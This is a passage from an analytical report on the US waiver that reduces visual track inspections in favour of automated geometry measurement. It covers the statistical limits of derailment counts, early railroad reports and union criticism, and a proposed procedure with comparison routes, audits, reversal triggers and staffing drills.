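In practice nobody knows the old derailment rate exactly, and it changes for reasons other than inspections. The US freight derailment rate fell by 18 per cent in 2024, according to a letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2025). If fewer inspections caused a 20 per cent rise during such a fall, the rate would end up at 98 per cent of its old level (0.82 × 1.2), and a before-and-after comparison would miss the rise. Comparing routes that have fewer inspections with similar ones that keep full inspection avoids this problem, but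 the owner would then need about 340 expected derailments on each set of routes.

A rise in accidents caused by track defects is even harder to detect in a count of all accidents. Murphy reports that track defects cause just over a quarter of accidents on or beside main lines. If they caused exactly a quarter, a 20 per cent rise in track-defect accidents would raise the total by only 5 per cent, and detecting that would take about 2,500 expected accidents.

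A short run without derailments is equally weak evidence. The Federal Railroad Administration (2021) told Congress that no derailments related to track geometry had occurred on any test territory. Zero derailments is compatible with an expected number of up to about three. More importantly, frequent geometry measurement should prevent such derailments, so any harm from fewer visual inspections would be more likely to appear in derailments with other causes, such as broken rails or failed joints.

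### The first months of use

Four large railroads began using the waiver in 2026.

| Railroad | Start | Extent | Visual inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific | 29 March | About 2,200 track miles | Cut to one a week, according to BMWED |
| BNSF | 5 April in the south, 5 July in the north | About 24,000 track miles | Cut to one a week in the south, according to BMWED |
| CSX | July | More than 4,500 track miles planned | Not reported |
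| Norfolk Southern | August | Includes the line through Altoona, Pennsylvania | Not reduced around Altoona, according to the railroad |

CSX planned to use nine unstaffed boxcars, two conventional geometry cars and one locomotive-mounted system, according to Leffler's *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*.

Results under the waiver are easy to misread. Four trains derailed just west of Altoona in 2026, two of them after the waiver took effect there on 2 August. But Norfolk Southern told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using automated measurement only to supplement them (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026). If so, the number of derailments there, high or low, would not be evidence for or against reducing inspections. The regulator notes in its conditions that data from a railroad that keeps all its visual inspections cannot show that fewer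 are safe. Anyone analysing the waiver therefore needs the number of inspections each route actually received.

BMWED, a union campaigning against the waiver, summarises the first monthly reports, which came from Union Pacific and BNSF, in *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026). Human inspectors found about 3,573 defects and automated systems about 454. The union contrasts this with the industry's claim that automation finds 200 defects for every one found by eye. The two ratios conflict mainly because the union counts defects of every type.

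The union also points out that inspectors found defects on track that the machines had recently measured. Some were probably types that geometry systems cannot detect, and others may have developed after the measurement. An analyst would need the type and likely age of each defect to tell which ones the machines should have caught.

A more serious concern is that the railroads may not have met the conditions. Monthly measurement is the justification for reducing inspections, but BNSF reported more than 1,000 untested miles and Union Pacific more than 100. BNSF's report also left out derailments, which it was supposed to list. Three Union Pacific routes exceeded the limit for severe defects and should have gone back to two inspections a week. The track may not have been poor, since in groups as small as Union Pacific's, one severe defect on each route could be enough to exceed the limit.

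Union Pacific reported three derailments on waiver territory in just over a month. If one derailment were normal for that period, three or more would happen by chance about 8 per cent of the time; if two were normal, the figure would be 32 per cent. The union gives neither the normal number nor the causes, so the three derailments do not yet support any conclusion.

Congress could end the experiment before better evidence is available. The bipartisan Secure Tracks Act would write into law the requirement for two visual inspections a week.

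### A procedure for other owners

An owner can keep the best parts of the US design (one modest step, limits set in advance, public data and automatic reversal) and also check directly for the kinds of problems the cancelled inspections used to find.

The owner first sets up **comparison routes** by pairing routes with similar traffic, age and climate, then randomly choosing one of each pair to have fewer human inspections. Both should receive the same automated inspections, so that they differ only in how often people inspect them. US railroads choose their own waiver routes, which makes it hard to tell whether the results come from the change in inspections or from the choice of routes. If the first group does well for a year, human inspections can be reduced on the other routes too.

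**Unaided audits** show the effect of fewer inspections much sooner than derailment counts do. Every few months, inspectors from another district examine a sample of track on both sets of routes without seeing the machine's results or the local inspectors' reports. They record every defect that a person should have found. If halving the inspections doubles the number of undiscovered defects, as in the calculation above, the audit needs only enough track to include about 20 such defects on the comparison routes and 40 on the routes with fewer inspections. The auditors will miss some defects too, but the comparison remains fair as long as they miss the same share on both sets of routes.

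The owner should also examine each serious defect individually. Stored images and maintenance records can often show roughly when the defect appeared. If a cancelled inspection would have taken place between then and the defect's discovery, the reduction may have delayed the repair. A few such cases can justify restoring inspections years before the derailment figures could.

**Triggers** should cover the different ways in which the change can go wrong. The numbers in this draft are starting points.

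| What happens | What the owner does |
|---|---|
| The machine's defect rate exceeds the limit for a group | Restores full human inspection on that group the following week |
| A section stays above the limit on average for three months, even though its group is within it | Restores full inspection on that section |
| An audit finds at least 1.5 times as many undiscovered defects as on the comparison routes | Restores full inspection on all the reduced routes and repeats the audit |
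| The machine misses a scheduled run or leaves part of the route unmeasured | Restores full inspection there until it has usable results |
| A cancelled inspection would probably have found a dangerous defect | Restores full inspection on that route while someone investigates |
| A derailment or structural failure has no clear cause unrelated to inspection | Restores full inspection there until investigators know the cause |

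Under the US waiver, a railroad that misses a run must report it, along with any steps it took to reduce the risk, but the reporting condition does not itself require the railroad to restore the cancelled visual inspection. The fourth row adds that requirement.

Resuming the reduction should be harder than suspending it. In the earlier table, poor track in a 1,000-mile group stayed within the limit on 41 per cent of runs. If one good run were enough, the owner would often cut inspections again before the track had improved. Requiring two good runs in a row lowers the chance of this to about 17 per cent, and requiring three lowers it to 7 per cent.

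**Outage drills** test whether the owner can return to human inspection. Once or twice a year, a manager declares without warning that the automated system is out of service on one group of routes, and the district has to restore full human inspection there from the following week. The owner records what share of the inspections staff complete on time and which other work they drop. A US railroad that calculates its defect rates on a Saturday may have only until Sunday to start reorganising, so a plan that depends on hiring contractors would fail.

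The drill will quickly show whether there are enough staff to reverse the change. Suppose a group has 1,000 miles of track and an inspector covers 50 miles a day. Inspecting it once takes one inspector 20 working days, so two inspections a week require eight inspectors and one a week requires four. An owner that dismisses the other four saves their wages but can no longer restore the second weekly inspection when its own trigger requires it. If it keeps them on work that can wait a week or two, such as minor repairs, it can call them back. Trains' *House panel debates rail safety technology initiatives* reports that the railroads talk of having inspectors fix defects rather than find them. This would preserve the reserve if those workers stayed qualified and in practice as inspectors. The union doubts that this is the plan, because its membership has fallen by 30 per cent since 2016.

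Groups can share some of the reserve. With five groups of 1,000 miles, each with a 9 per cent chance of exceeding the severe-defect limit by bad luck, two or more would do so on the same run only about 7 per cent of the time. Four spare inspectors would therefore usually be enough for chance reversals. A software fault that disabled the measuring equipment on all five groups at once would call for 20. An owner that cannot keep that many needs to decide beforehand which routes it would inspect first, and where it would slow or stop trains until inspectors arrived.
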